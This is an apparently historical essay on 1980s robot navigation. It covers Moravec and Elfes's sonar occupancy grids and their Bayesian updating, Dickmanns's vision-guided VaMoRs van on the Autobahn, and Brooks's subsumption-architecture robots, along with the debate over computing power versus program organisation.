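A sonar reading of distance R means something lies at that distance, somewhere along an arc 30 degrees wide. The space between the sensor and the arc is probably empty, because anything there should have returned an earlier echo.

Moravec and Elfes wrote a formula for each. Take a point at distance δ from the sensor and at angle θ from the middle of the beam. Let ω be the width of the beam, ε the sensor's error and Rmin its minimum range. The certainty that the point is empty is

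[1 − ((δ − Rmin) / (R − ε − Rmin))²] × [1 − (2θ/ω)²]

This is highest close to the sensor in the middle of the beam, and falls to zero at the arc and at the beam's edges. For a reading of 10 feet, with an error of half a foot, it gives 0.77 for a point 5 feet straight ahead and 0.58 for a point at the same distance but 7.5 degrees to one side. The certainty that a point near the arc is occupied is

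[1 − ((δ − R) / ε)²] × [1 − (2θ/ω)²]

which peaks at distance R and falls to zero at distances R − ε and R + ε.

The program then applied these values to a horizontal grid of cells, each 6 inches square. Each cell had two numbers, one for the certainty that it was empty and one for the certainty that it was occupied. Both started at zero, which meant the cell's state was unknown.

### Trimming the arcs

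The program dealt with the empty regions first. If a cell already had an empty value of E and a new reading gave it e, the program changed the cell's value to E + e − E × e. Two readings of 0.5 give 0.75, and a third gives 0.875.

The program handled the arcs differently, because a reading means only that something is somewhere on the arc. For each arc, it multiplied every cell's occupied value by one minus its empty value, which reduced the occupied value wherever other readings had found empty space. It then scaled up the values along the arc so that they added up to 1.

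Suppose an arc crosses four cells and gives each an occupied value of 0.25, and other readings have given two of those cells an empty value of 0.8. The occupied values of those two cells fall to 0.05 each, so the four values total 0.6, and scaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.42, 0.42, 0.08 and 0.08. The object is now probably in one of two cells. The program then added the arc to the map, using the same formula as for empty regions. In the finished map, each cell kept the larger of its occupied and empty values, with a minus sign if that was the empty one, so the map ran from −1 to 1, with zero for unknown.

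As the robot moves, the cones of empty space from its new readings rule out the wrong parts of the earlier arcs. Moravec and Elfes reported that a few hundred readings and less than a second of VAX time produced a map of a 1,000-square-foot area that placed objects to within a foot. They pointed out that this is less surprising than it sounds, because such a map may contain only about 100 feet of walls and edges to locate.

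The combining rule favoured emptiness, which was risky near smooth walls. If ten mistaken readings each give a cell an empty value of 0.3, their combined value reaches 0.97. When a correct echo comes back from that cell, the program multiplies the cell's occupied value by 0.03, and most of the occupied probability goes to other cells on the arc. Scattered errors do little of this damage, but a smooth wall can cause the same error repeatedly.

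### Finding the robot by matching maps

A robot that estimates its position from its own movements gradually loses track of where it is, and its map becomes inaccurate, as the Cart's did outdoors. To correct this, Moravec and Elfes proposed that the robot build a new map and find the shift and rotation that best fit it onto an old one.

To score a trial position, the program multiplied each cell of one map by the cell it landed on in the other, then added the products. Two occupied cells raised the score, and so did two empty ones, because empty cells had negative values and the product of two negative numbers is positive. An occupied cell on an empty one lowered the score, and unknown cells contributed nothing.

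Trying every position this way is very slow. A map n cells wide has n² cells, and the two directions of shift and the rotation each have about n trial values, so the search needs about n⁵ multiplications. For a map 50 cells wide, that is 312 million. The table shows how Moravec and Elfes reduced the time.

| Method | How the work grows with n | Time on the VAX |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply every cell at every trial position | n⁵ | A good fraction of an hour |
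| Multiply only where one map has an occupied cell | n⁴ | A few minutes |
| Also search shrunken copies of the maps first | Slightly faster than n | Under a second |

The last improvement was the coarse-to-fine search from the Cart's correlator, applied to maps instead of pictures. Each shrunken copy of a map kept the highest value from every block of four cells so that thin walls didn't vanish. After finding a match at one level, the program had to try only three values for each of the two shifts and for the rotation at the next level, 27 positions in all. Together, the two improvements made matching roughly a thousand times faster on the same computer.

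Two maps of the same place still didn't fit well, because the thin bands of occupied cells could lie several cells apart. Moravec and Elfes solved this by blurring the occupied areas about 2 feet for a map made from 100 readings and 1 foot for a map made from 200. The program could then match maps of about 3,000 cells to within 6 inches and 3 degrees in one second. Moravec later made the matching more precise by fitting a curve to the scores around the best match, which usually located the robot to within a quarter of a cell.

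Bernt Schiele and James Crowley, in Grenoble, wrote in 1994 that the existing methods of finding a robot's position from occupancy grids were unreliable and required a lot of computation. In their experiments, matching straight lines found in the two grids being compared worked better.

Matching always leaves some error, and Elfes's *Using Occupancy Grids for Mobile Robot Perception and Navigation* (1989) describes two ways to allow for it. If the map stays fixed to the room, the program blurs each new set of readings by the robot's accumulated uncertainty about its position, so new readings add less and less. If the map stays fixed to the robot, the program blurs the old map a little after every move. The robot's surroundings then stay sharp while places it left long ago fade, which is more useful for avoiding obstacles.

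### How well it worked

In the 1984 paper's runs, Neptune stopped about every metre, added its readings to a single map, and planned the next move with the route planner that Thorpe had written for FIDO. It relied on its own estimate of how far it had moved instead of map matching. It crossed the laboratory, a cluttered room 30 feet by 15, using less than a minute of computing time.

The crossing took about nine stops at under seven seconds each. The laboratory's fastest stereo program, at 30 to 60 seconds a step, would have taken roughly five to nine minutes for the same crossing, and the Cart's program about two hours.

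Grids mainly improved reliability. In *Robot Evidence Grids*, Martin and Moravec (1996) wrote that the Cart's program was still unreliable at crossing a room after ten years of development, while the first grid program succeeded every time. They blamed the Cart's failures on too few measurements and poor treatment of uncertainty. The older programs fixed each feature's position early, and a few wrong positions could ruin everything that followed. On a grid, one bad reading changes some cells slightly, and later readings can correct them.

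Moravec and Blackwell (1991), in *Learning Sensor Models for Evidence Grids*, put the older programs' success rate at about three in four on 30-metre courses and called the grid's failure rate "vanishingly small", but they gave no counts of runs. Their figure for the older programs fits Martin and Moravec's figure of one failure about every 100 metres. At that rate, a robot would finish 74% of 30-metre courses. But it would also finish 91% of crossings of a 9-metre room, so Neptune would have needed about 33 crossings in a row without a failure to show with much confidence that the grid was better.

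The robots that Denning built provided stronger evidence than Neptune's crossings because they tested the whole method, including the map matching that the crossings had left out. Moravec (1988), in *Sensor Fusion in Certainty Grids for Mobile Robots*, reported that the Denning robots had driven long circuits for hours at a time, even with people milling about. At key intersections they paused for three seconds to build a map and three more to match it to an old one, which corrected their position.

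### From an improvised rule to Bayes's theorem

Moravec admitted that the laboratory had made up its combining rules as it went along. One version stored a single certainty C in each cell. If a sensor detected something there with strength P, the program changed C to C + P − C × P, and if it found nothing, to C × (1 − P). The same readings should give the same result in any order, but under this rule they do not. For example, if a cell starts at 0.125 and gets one detection and one non-detection, each with a strength of 0.5, it ends at 0.28 if the detection comes first and at 0.53 if it comes second.

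Moravec thanked Peter Cheeseman, a researcher who applied probability theory to AI, for setting him on a better course. The new approach used Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a cell is occupied divided by the probability that it is empty. If A is everything the robot has measured so far and B is a new reading, then

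odds given A and B = (odds given A × odds given B) / prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before any measurement. If the prior probability is 0.5, they equal 1 and drop out of the formula, so the program only has to multiply.

Suppose a cell starts with a 0.5 probability of being occupied, and three readings, each taken alone, would change that probability to 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4. The corresponding odds are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, 2.33 and 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. Their product is 3.6, which gives a probability of 3.6/(1 + 3.6) = 0.78. The order of the readings does not affect the result.

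Programs can do this even faster with the logarithm of the odds, because they can add logarithms instead of multiplying odds. Moravec and Blackwell stored four times the base-2 logarithm, rounded to a whole number that fits in eight bits. The readings in the example become 5, 5 and −2, which add up to 8, or a probability of 0.80. The rounding loses little accuracy. Moravec and Blackwell calculated the values for every possible reading in advance and kept them in a table, so updating a cell took three additions and a check that the cell was inside the map.

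The prior probability that a cell is occupied need not be 0.5, since most of a room is empty. For Denning's 32-by-32-cell map, Moravec suggested 1/8, the share of cells that would be occupied if the room had walls around the edge and nothing else. A reading of 0.4 would then count as evidence for an object, because it is well above 1/8. The laboratory eventually went back to 0.5. Martin and Moravec explained that the first reading in any area outweighed the small amount of information in the prior, and that a prior of 0.5 made it simpler to combine maps.

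*Sonar-based real-world mapping and navigation* (Elfes, 1987) described a complete system built on sonar maps, and by 1989 Elfes had a general method for any sensor that measures distance. The method begins with a description of the sensor, which gives the probability of each possible reading when the nearest object is at a given distance. The program uses this to calculate how a reading should change each cell's probability, and the result becomes the prior for the next reading.

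Moravec said only that the early results after the change of theory were at least as good as before. The change halved the storage, because his own analysis and Ken Stewart's work mapping the sea floor with sonar showed that one number per cell was enough.

However, the second number had been useful in one way. When sensors disagreed strongly about a cell, both its empty and occupied values were high. With a single probability, evidence of 0.9 and 0.1 combines to 0.5, the same value as a cell no sensor has reached. Both cells are uncertain, but Martin and Moravec thought the distinction valuable for planning because a robot might want to look at the disputed cell more urgently.

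### When readings share their errors

Multiplying the odds is correct only if the errors in different readings are independent. Once it is known whether a cell is occupied or empty, one reading must not help predict the next. Moravec and Blackwell wrote that they "dangerously" assumed this.

A smooth wall breaks the assumption that readings are independent. Suppose a robot stands still and fires ten pulses at a wall from the same angle, and each pulse bounces away from the sensor. Each reading then wrongly gives the wall's cell a 0.3 probability of being occupied, or odds of about 0.43. Multiplying the odds from all ten readings gives a probability of about 0.0002. The program is now almost certain that the cell is empty, although the ten readings repeat the same error and provide no more evidence than one.

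The corridor outside Moravec's office was 4 feet wide with walls of smooth painted board, and about seven readings in eight struck the walls at a glancing angle. The sensor description that the group had written by hand from Polaroid's specifications worked well in the cluttered laboratory, where surfaces faced in all directions, but failed completely in the corridor.

To measure the failure, Moravec and Blackwell compared the program's map with a correct one they had made by hand. A cell with probability p of being right scored 1 + log₂ p, so a cell certain to be right scores 1, an unknown cell scores 0, and a cell with only a 0.1 probability of being right scores −2.3. A perfect map of the corridor would have scored 578. The map built from the hand-written description scored far below zero, which is worse than a blank map.

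They then had a program adjust nine numbers in the sensor description, such as the width of the beam and the certainty of an echo at different ranges, to get the best score on 648 readings from the corridor. The search took several weeks on a Sparc workstation, then several days on a parallel computer. The adjusted description gave each corridor reading much less weight. The best map scored 424, and they judged it easily good enough for most navigation.

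Martin and Moravec's score comes from the same data that trained the program, so it overstates how well the description would work elsewhere. They also tried the description on a simulated laboratory, where it produced usable but more cautious maps that left places far from the robot's path uncertain. A later description with 21 adjustable numbers scored about 550 on the corridor data by marking places beyond the sensors' reach as occupied or empty. They recognised this as overfitting, or learning the peculiarities of the training data.

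Elfes's method also treated the cells as independent, although a cell next to a piece of wall usually contains wall too. A sonar echo also links the cells along its arc, because at least one of them must be occupied. If only two cells on an arc could still be occupied, each with a probability of 0.5, treating them as independent gives a one in four chance that both are empty, which the echo has ruled out. Elfes noted that accounting for such links would take more computing. The 1984 rule had a scaling step that allowed for the links within a single arc. The single-number version dropped that step, but Martin and Moravec reported no significant difference in performance. Moravec and Dong Woo Cho also tried using the map so far to interpret each new reading. In the laboratory's early tests this took longer and gave slightly worse maps, though Cho and a colleague later got much better results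 with it among smooth walls.

### Sonar and stereo in one map

Any sensor that measures distance can contribute to the same grid, and a program can combine two finished maps by adding the logarithms cell by cell. Matthies and Elfes (1988), in *Integration of sonar and stereo range data using a grid-based representation*, tried this with sonar and a kind of stereo vision that needed very little computation. The stereo program, which Matthies had developed with Bernard Serey, matched edges along a single row of pixels in the two cameras' pictures. It gave distances only in a horizontal slice, which was all a flat map needed.

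Sonar and stereo fail in different circumstances. Stereo needs contrast, so it misses plain surfaces that sonar detects well. Stereo measures direction accurately but distance less accurately as objects get farther away, while sonar measures distance accurately and direction poorly. On the robot Neptune, sonar detected the left edge of a barrel that stereo missed because the barrel looked too much like its background. Elsewhere, stereo showed that an area was open after the wide sonar beam had marked it as occupied.

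The correction worked because the sensors gave evidence of different strength about each place. If sonar gives a cell a probability of 0.6 of being occupied and stereo gives it 0.2, the combined odds are 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, or a probability of 0.27. This estimate is only as good as the sensor descriptions. If the sonar description overstates the certainty of its readings, as it did in the corridor, a wrong sonar reading can outweigh a correct one from the cameras.

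### What the grid needed from the computer

A 30-degree beam that reaches 10 feet covers about 26 square feet of floor, or 105 cells of 6 inches. One reading from each sensor in a ring of 24 changes about 2,500 cells in total. Each cell needs three additions and a check, so the update takes about 10,000 operations, or a hundredth of a second on a 1 MIPS computer. Collecting the readings would take longer, about a second and a half if the ring fired one sensor at a time and waited for echoes from 35 feet.

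Carnegie Mellon University's later summary page, *2D Mapping using Sonar Sensors*, gives ten million computations a second as the speed that allowed "quite reliable" 2D mapping and navigation in real time. This is higher than the VAX's speed because a robot must match maps and plan routes as well as update cells, all without stopping.

The sonar maps were denser than FIDO's and took far less computing. Some of the reduction came from the sensor, which measured distance directly and so did the hardest part of the job. The grid therefore doesn't show that vision needs little computing. It does support Moravec's earlier remark that rangefinders deliver little information, since a round of sonar gives 24 numbers, compared with more than 60,000 in a single television picture.

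But the reliability came mostly from how the program stored its measurements, which did not require a new computer. A map of 3,000 cells with two numbers in each takes 6,000 words of memory, less than one of the Cart's pictures, and the Cart's computer was faster than the VAX. In 1988 Moravec admitted that the laboratory had adopted grids reluctantly, perhaps because of habits formed when memories were too small for large arrays. He also pointed out that the Cart's program had contained a small grid, the 1,000-cell histogram that combined its estimates of each feature's distance. He called this the most error-tolerant step in the program, which then kept only the highest peak and discarded the other evidence.

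In 1979 Moravec had the computer and the principle, but he had not yet thought of applying the principle to the whole floor. This is evidence against his view that hardware was the bottleneck, at least for avoiding obstacles indoors. The corridor case supports his view, because the laboratory could not have adjusted its sensor description for smooth walls in 1984. The adjustment took weeks on a Sparc workstation and would have taken most of a year on the VAX, which was about 15 times slower. But even in this case, a better search method later cut the time to hours.

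By 1988 Moravec had also concluded that very complicated programs, because they were slow, were probably not the best way to learn about programming robots. He now believed that programs of intermediate complexity would get the laboratory to its goals fastest.

The flat map had a serious limitation because the beam passed over low obstacles at close range. The sensors were 31 inches above the floor, and 3 feet away the bottom of the beam was 21 inches up. A box 20 inches high would be inside the beam when the robot was 6 feet away, but below the beam at 3 feet. The robot would mark the box on its map as it approached, then begin to erase it just before reaching it.

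A three-dimensional map would solve this problem but needs much more computing. With 6-inch cells the increase is modest, since a room of 30 by 15 by 8 feet has 1,800 cells in a flat map and 28,800 in a three-dimensional one. But a map that shows the shape of a chair needs cells of perhaps 2 inches, or nearly 780,000 for the same room. A 10-foot sonar beam would cover about 15,000 of them. Filling the map would also take far more than 24 readings at one height. A thousand readings at each stop would take a 1 MIPS computer about a minute, before any matching or planning. Matching would be harder too, because a three-dimensional map can shift in three directions and turn about three axes, so refining a match would mean trying 729 positions at each level instead of 27.

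Stewart showed that a vehicle could build three-dimensional maps if it had enough time. His program for small submarines used a grid of 128 by 128 by 64 cells, about a million, and mapped the wreck of the USS *Monitor*, an American Civil War battleship. It ran on a Sun computer and could keep up with a sonar that sent out about one pulse a second. But his simulated tests used about 60,000 readings, which would take nearly 17 hours to collect at that rate. For the robot Uranus, Moravec planned two kinds of flat map, one of obstacles and one of floor that was safe to cross, and meant to add more layers as faster processors became available.

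Other laboratories soon took up the flat version. Martin and Moravec's bibliography lists work from Warsaw, Rome, Amsterdam, Madrid and Yokohama by 1996, including many variations on the combining rule. Occupancy grids are still a standard map for robots that drive on floors, although laser rangefinders, whose beams are much narrower, have largely replaced sonar. The Robot Operating System, a widely used collection of free robot software, includes a standard format for exchanging occupancy grids. Each cell holds a probability from 0 to 100, or −1 if it is unknown, so unexplored cells can now be told apart from cells with conflicting evidence.

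## Robots of the 1980s that moved fast on small computers

In 1987 a five-ton van drove itself along more than 20 km of empty motorway in Bavaria at up to 96 km/h, using video cameras and about a dozen microprocessors. Ernst Dickmanns, a control engineer at the University of the Federal Armed Forces in Munich, led the work. That year Moravec's laboratory ran FIDO on a computer capable of 100 million arithmetic operations a second, and its robot moved at a tenth of a metre a second. At MIT, Rodney Brooks, who had helped Moravec with the Cart, was building robots that moved quickly around offices with less computing power than the van had. Dickmanns's and Brooks's groups both chose tasks that needed little vision and computed only what those tasks required.

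### Starting with easy problems

Dickmanns came from aerospace research, where he had seen how long computers took to process single snapshots from aircraft and satellites. In *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving*, Dickmanns (2015) recalled that when he moved to Munich in 1975, he reasoned that microprocessors became about ten times faster every four or five years. That was roughly the time a German doctorate takes, so five generations of doctoral students would see a millionfold gain. He expected computers would then process pictures as fast as a video camera delivered them.

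Moravec assumed almost the same rate of growth in 1976 and asked for the same factor of a million. Dickmanns did not think existing computers were good enough for vision in general. He looked for problems that small computers could already solve and planned to work up to harder ones as processors improved.

The first was to balance a hinged rod on an electric cart by watching it with a camera, which his group demonstrated in 1982. The rod was between 0.5 and 2 metres long, and the cart had to move quickly to keep it upright. The program predicted where the rod would appear and searched less than 1% of each picture, which two 8-bit microprocessors could handle. The group then docked a vehicle that floated on a cushion of air, and after that turned to driving on roads.

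Dickmanns chose the Autobahn because it was visually simple by design but also useful. It has no junctions, traffic lights, pedestrians or cyclists, and its lanes are well marked. Its curves also follow a rule. German engineers lay out fast roads as a series of clothoids, curves whose curvature (one divided by the radius) changes steadily with distance. A program therefore needs only two numbers to describe the road just ahead: the curvature C₀ at the van and the rate C₁ at which it changes. At a distance l ahead, the road has moved sideways by about

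C₀l²/2 + C₁l³/6

A steady curve with a radius of 1,000 metres is 45 cm away from a straight line at a distance of 30 metres. The Cart had no similar formula for the shape of a chair.

### Predicting where the road will appear

Dickmanns and Graefe (1988), in *Dynamic Monocular Machine Vision*, described two ways to build a vision system that keeps up with a camera. One was "brute force", which relied on a computer with a high MIPS rating. They quoted an estimate by Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon that dividing a picture into regions takes 1,000 operations per pixel. A picture of 100,000 pixels would need 100 million operations, and finishing them in the 50 milliseconds they allowed would take a computer of about 2,000 MIPS.

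The other way was to use what the program already knew. Dickmanns's method went through the same steps for every picture:

1. The program kept estimates of the van's position in its lane, its heading and speed, and the road's two curvature numbers.
2. It used the laws of motion to calculate how these would change before the next picture.
3. It used perspective to calculate where the edges of the lane should then appear.
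4. Each of several processors read a window of 32 by 32 pixels around one of these places and searched for an edge at about the expected angle.
5. The program compared the positions it found with those it had predicted, and corrected its estimates.
6. It calculated the steering and speed from the corrected estimates.

The correction in step 5 came from the Kalman filter, a standard tool of control engineering. For a single number, it works like this:

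new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is between 0 and 1, and is larger the more reliable the measurement is compared with the prediction. If the program predicts that the van is 20 cm left of the lane's centre, the position measured from the picture is 30 cm left, and K is 0.4, the new estimate is 24 cm left. The full version corrects all the estimates together, including quantities that can't be measured from a single picture, such as sideways speed.

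Other groups usually calculated speed from the positions measured in two successive pictures, but this magnifies errors. If two positions 80 milliseconds apart are each wrong by 2 cm in opposite directions, the speed is wrong by half a metre a second. Dickmanns's program avoided this problem and did not have to store old pictures.

The method also worked better the faster it ran. Dickmanns and Graefe pointed out that most features move by only one or two pixels from one video picture to the next, so a program that keeps up with the camera only has to search a small area. A slower program has to search farther, which slows it down more. The Cart's view could shift by a quarter of its width between stops. Dickmanns therefore insisted on at least ten pictures a second, while most other groups spent many seconds or minutes on each one and hoped for faster computers.

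Speed therefore mattered, but mainly as a threshold. The problem was much easier for a computer that could just manage ten pictures a second than for one that could not. Moravec's program, which took about half a minute to get one good picture from its digitiser, was far below this threshold.

### The runs of 1986 and 1987

Dickmanns's institute bought the van in 1984 and called it VaMoRs, from the German for "experimental vehicle for autonomous mobility and computer vision". Its vision system, the BVV2, combined ordinary 16-bit Intel microprocessors in a special arrangement that let each one take its own window of the image directly from the incoming video signal. The processors found a few edges every 80 milliseconds.

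In December 1986 the group demonstrated the van VaMoRs to Daimler-Benz on a skidpan, a test surface for cars, in Stuttgart. The van accelerated along a painted line to 36 km/h and then had to follow a curve onto a circle, whose edge was marked only by the boundary between pale concrete and dark stone. It slowed to about 7 metres a second to keep its sideways acceleration to 1 metre per second squared, which implies a radius of about 50 metres. According to the group's web page *Skidpan demo to Daimler-Benz AG in 1986*, the painted line met the circle at a slight kink, and the team left the kink in to see what the system would do.

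The motorway runs took place in the spring and summer of 1987 on a new stretch near Dingolfing, which was closed to the public because a bridge was late and still lacked some lane markings. The director of the regional motorway authority offered it for tests. The van reached 96 km/h, the fastest its engine could manage, and Dickmanns and Graefe reported that it drove the whole stretch several times in various kinds of weather. At top speed it moved about 2 metres between pictures, so each piece of road appeared in about 12 pictures as the van approached from 30 to 5 metres away.

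The group wrote in the proceedings of a 1992 conference, *XVIIth ISPRS Congress (Part B5)*, that a PC with an Intel 80286 processor and the BVV2's 8086 boards had been enough for this. An 8086 at its highest clock rate executed roughly 0.75 million instructions per second (MIPS), so a dozen came to about 9 MIPS. That is less than four times the speed of the KL-10 that drove the Cart, and less than a two-hundredth of the speed that Reddy's estimate implies. Each processor could execute about 60 instructions for each pixel of its window in one cycle.

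The computers were slow but physically large. Dickmanns explained that in the late 1980s, carrying the cameras and computers took a large van with industrial racks and a generator of almost 10 kilowatts.

These runs conflict with Moravec's account of when robots could drive fast. In 2004 Moravec wrote that robotics began to have more than 1 MIPS of computing power in about 1990, and that robots then succeeded at "impossible dreams" such as driving long distances fast. VaMoRs had driven fast for 20 km three years earlier. It had more than 1 MIPS, but only because Dickmanns and Graefe had divided the work among a dozen slow processors. The drives Moravec had in mind were much longer and on roads with other traffic, so the Munich runs disprove his date for fast driving more clearly than his claim that it needed more computing.

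They also support Schmidt's 1971 conclusion that keeping a car in its lane would take little of a computer's capability. Like Schmidt's line follower, VaMoRs searched for the line only where it expected to find it, but it drove about 75 times as fast and had a much better model of the vehicle and the road.

### Off the marked road

Dickmanns (1986) did not expect the method to work everywhere. In *Computer Vision in Road Vehicles*, he ranked types of road by how difficult they are for a vision system and proposed starting with the motorway, the easiest. In towns, the system would have to watch for pedestrians and cyclists who move erratically. Rural roads might have no markings, and almost any animal, vehicle or human activity could appear on them. "No standard can be expected," he wrote. He thought autonomous guidance was one or two decades away.

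The method saved computing by ignoring most of the picture, often more than 90% of it. This was safe at Dingolfing because the road was closed and nothing could enter from the side. In traffic, a program also has to notice things it did not predict, so it must examine parts of the picture where it has no reason to look. Dickmanns and Graefe admitted that it was not yet clear which features would reveal an obstacle. They had never needed more than about ten features in their experiments, and guessed that 1,000 would probably be enough for quite complicated scenes.

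Even on a marked road, messier scenes needed more computing. Tree shadows created strong edges across the road that the system could mistake for the road's borders. The group added faster Intel 80386 boards after the 1987 runs and reported that they made road recognition much more robust among such shadows. In 1988, a Daimler-Benz bus with the Munich vision system stopped for a dustbin from 40 km/h. This was progress beyond following the road, although the dustbin was stationary and on a test track. Judging whether a box in the road was empty, as in Schmidt's example, was still far off.

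By contrast, the early software of the American military's Autonomous Land Vehicle, a large programme of the same period, tried to build a three-dimensional model of the road from whole pictures. Its computers took from many seconds to minutes to process each picture, and the vehicles drove slowly. The programme had far more money than Dickmanns, and its goals also included driving across open country, where his road formula would have been useless.

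### Brooks's layers

Brooks worked with Moravec on most aspects of the Cart for its last two years at the old laboratory. Moravec wrote that his doctorate might have taken ten years without Brooks. Brooks then spent time at Carnegie Mellon and MIT, and by the mid-1980s he was building robots on principles nearly opposite to the Cart's.

The Cart took pictures, mapped, planned and then moved, a cycle Brooks called the sense-model-plan-act framework. The robot could not move until the earlier stages had finished, and a mistake in an early stage carried through to the rest. In 1986 Brooks introduced an alternative, the subsumption architecture. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he described it as a stack of layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour by itself. A builder gets the lowest layer working first, then adds another on top without changing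 the one below.

Each layer consists of small units called augmented finite state machines. A unit has a few registers that hold numbers, some timers, and a short list of states. It changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out, and may then send a message along a wire to another unit or to a motor. The units run at the same time and share no memory.

A higher layer could take over a wire in a lower layer by blocking its messages, which Brooks called inhibition, or by replacing them with its own, which he called suppression. On most of his robots a unit could send a message every 0.04 seconds. Each message from the higher layer kept control of the wire for 0.08 seconds, so the lower layer regained control almost immediately when the higher one stopped sending.

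Rodney Brooks's first robot, Allen, had sonar sensors and three layers of control. The lowest treated every echo as a force pushing the robot away, which weakened with the square of the distance. The robot added up these forces and moved in the resulting direction if the total was large enough. A separate reflex stopped it if something was right in front. With this layer alone, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then scurry away. The second layer picked a random direction about every 10 seconds and combined it with the forces, so Allen wandered without hitting things. The third used the sonar to find distant places and steered towards them, measuring the robot's progress from its wheels.

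At this time, Moravec and Elfes were combining the same kind of sonar readings in their occupancy grids. Allen's lowest layer needed no map because it always reacted to the latest echoes. Brooks explained that "the world is its own best model", always up to date and complete in every detail, so a robot should look at it often instead of storing a copy.

### What the robots did

The later robots ran on surprisingly little hardware.

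| Robot | Computing | Sensors | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | A Lisp machine (a workstation for AI programs), off the robot | Sonar, wheel measurements | Avoided people and objects, wandered, headed for distant places |
| Tom and Jerry | One chip of 256 logic gates each | Four infrared sensors, each giving one bit | Toy cars that chased moving objects without hitting them |
| Herbert | 24 slow 8-bit microprocessors on the robot | 30 infrared sensors, a laser depth scanner, sensors on its hand | Wandered into offices and took empty drinks cans from desks |
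| Squirt | One 8-bit computer running 1,300 bytes of program | A light sensor and two microphones | Hid in dark corners and moved towards noises after they stopped |

Another robot, Genghis, weighed 1 kilogram and walked over rough ground on six legs. No part of its control system represented the position of the whole robot, or even of a whole leg.

Herbert was the most ambitious of them. Its modules did not communicate with each other. When the laser system found a can, it drove the robot until the arm was lined up with the can. The arm's modules began to search when they detected that the wheels had stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something broke a beam between its fingers, so a person could also hand Herbert a can.

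Its vision system, though, was fairly large for its time. The laser scanner measured a grid of 256 by 32 distances every second, and four of the processors could each spend about 30 instructions on each distance. That comes to nearly a million instructions a second, about the speed of the VAX on which Moravec's laboratory ran FIDO, just to find shapes like drinks cans. The laser also supplied the distances directly, while FIDO had to calculate them from pictures. Tom and Jerry needed extremely little computing because each of their sensors produced a single bit, and 256 gates are enough to handle four bits.

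Brooks's group also had to bring back a form of map. Its robot Toto had 12 sonar sensors and a compass, and it could travel to a place that somebody chose by pressing a button. To do this, it stored landmarks such as walls and corridors as it passed them, and recorded which were next to each other. The map was spread over many small units and was far less detailed than an occupancy grid, but it was still a model of the world. Toto needed it because the destination was out of sight.

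### Brooks on the Cart and on computing power

In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) wrote that the Cart, Shakey and the French robot Hilare all operated "excruciatingly slowly", although their surroundings hardly changed and they used the most powerful computers available to their builders. Most of the computing went on perception and building models, and relatively little on planning and acting. In a footnote he recalled that even shadows moving with the sun had made the Cart fail.

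Brooks concluded that the model was the problem. He did not believe that computer vision would ever deliver the complete three-dimensional descriptions that AI programs expected, and he thought that animals and people managed without them. He scorned researchers who accepted slow programs because faster computers "were always just around the corner". As evidence he cited the Autonomous Land Vehicle. After the three-dimensional road models came out "ludicrously wrong", teams at Martin Marietta and Carnegie Mellon dropped them. Their new programs found the road in the picture and steered to keep it in the right place, and both teams' programs drove successfully.

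He was only partly right about the Cart. Seeing and modelling did take most of its time, but about a third of each lurch went on getting usable pictures from a faulty digitiser, which had nothing to do with models. FIDO kept the Cart's method of mapping obstacles and planning a route, and did both in about 3 seconds on a slower computer, so the Cart's model was slow largely because of how Moravec had programmed it. The Cart also needed its model more than Allen did, since its destination was many metres away, behind obstacles, and it had no sensor to measure its own movement.

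Dickmanns's van is another difficulty for Brooks because it relied on a spatial model. The program estimated the road's curvature and the van's position and speed in metres, and the van was much faster than the vehicles Brooks praised for steering by the picture alone. But the model was small, with only the few quantities needed to stay in a lane. The designers of both the van and the MIT robots decided in advance what was relevant and ignored the rest.

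Brooks argued that the type of computer researchers used had misled AI, because a machine with one fast processor and a large, passive memory encourages programs that search through stored symbols, while a brain has a huge number of slow units working at once. He agreed with Moravec that mobility, sharp vision and survival in a changing world are a necessary basis for intelligence, and in 1990 he credited him with arguing this "rather eloquently."

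### Narrow tasks and general seeing

Moravec could accept nearly all of these results, since he had already argued in his thesis that undemanding tasks need little information. He thought navigating "the crowded everyday world" would require methods and processing power that did not yet exist.

Moravec's 1976 estimate put human vision at 10 billion pixel-operations a second. If each of the van's dozen processors handled one window 12.5 times a second, the van examined about 150,000 pixels a second. If finding an edge counts as one operation per pixel, this is about 1/65,000 of the work of human vision, and by Moravec's timing for the KA-10 the van should have needed about 25 KA-10s. Its dozen processors were equivalent to about 14. The figures are too rough for this match to mean much, since some processors did other work and an edge search may count as several operations. But they show that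 a van driving at 96 km/h on 9 MIPS is not evidence against an estimate that human vision needs a million PDP-10s.

The 1980s robots did only narrow tasks, so it is hard to tell from them which view is right. Brooks can attribute their success on small computers to the right organisation, and Moravec can attribute it to easy tasks. A robot that recognised most of what it met in an ordinary room on a few MIPS would have refuted Moravec. A robot with thousands of MIPS that still failed, however its programmers reorganised the software, would also have counted heavily against him, but neither robot existed.

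Moravec and Brooks made different predictions about richer tasks. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) compared the best robots of the day to the simpler invertebrates, which is a fair description of Genghis and Squirt. He expected computers to become a thousand times more powerful within a decade and to make possible robots with the senses and movement of reptiles. Brooks expected robots to improve as builders added more behaviours. In 1990 he listed the problems that his approach had to solve soon: how to get more than about a dozen behaviours to cooperate, how to combine information from several senses when a task really needs it, and how to automate the building of behaviours and the connections between them. He did not list a need for faster processors.

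The economist Robin Hanson suggested a way to tell such views apart when he commented on a later paper by Moravec in 1998. He pointed out that if a field is short of knowledge, there is no particular reason to expect its abilities to keep pace with the available computing power. Moravec's view implies that robots should improve steadily as computers do, while Brooks's implies that they should improve when somebody finds a better way to organise them.

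The evidence from the 1980s is mixed. The 80386 boards improved the van's road recognition among shadows, as Moravec would expect. But by Dickmanns's account, the Munich method was about ten times as fast as its rivals in 1987 with no more hardware than they had, and that gain came from organisation. Brooks was planning to give his next robot, Seymour, nine low-resolution cameras and enough onboard processing to handle about ten pictures a second. Seymour would need much more computing than any of his earlier robots, and this need arose as soon as he wanted his robots to depend on vision.

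## The retina estimate of 1988 and its revision in 1998

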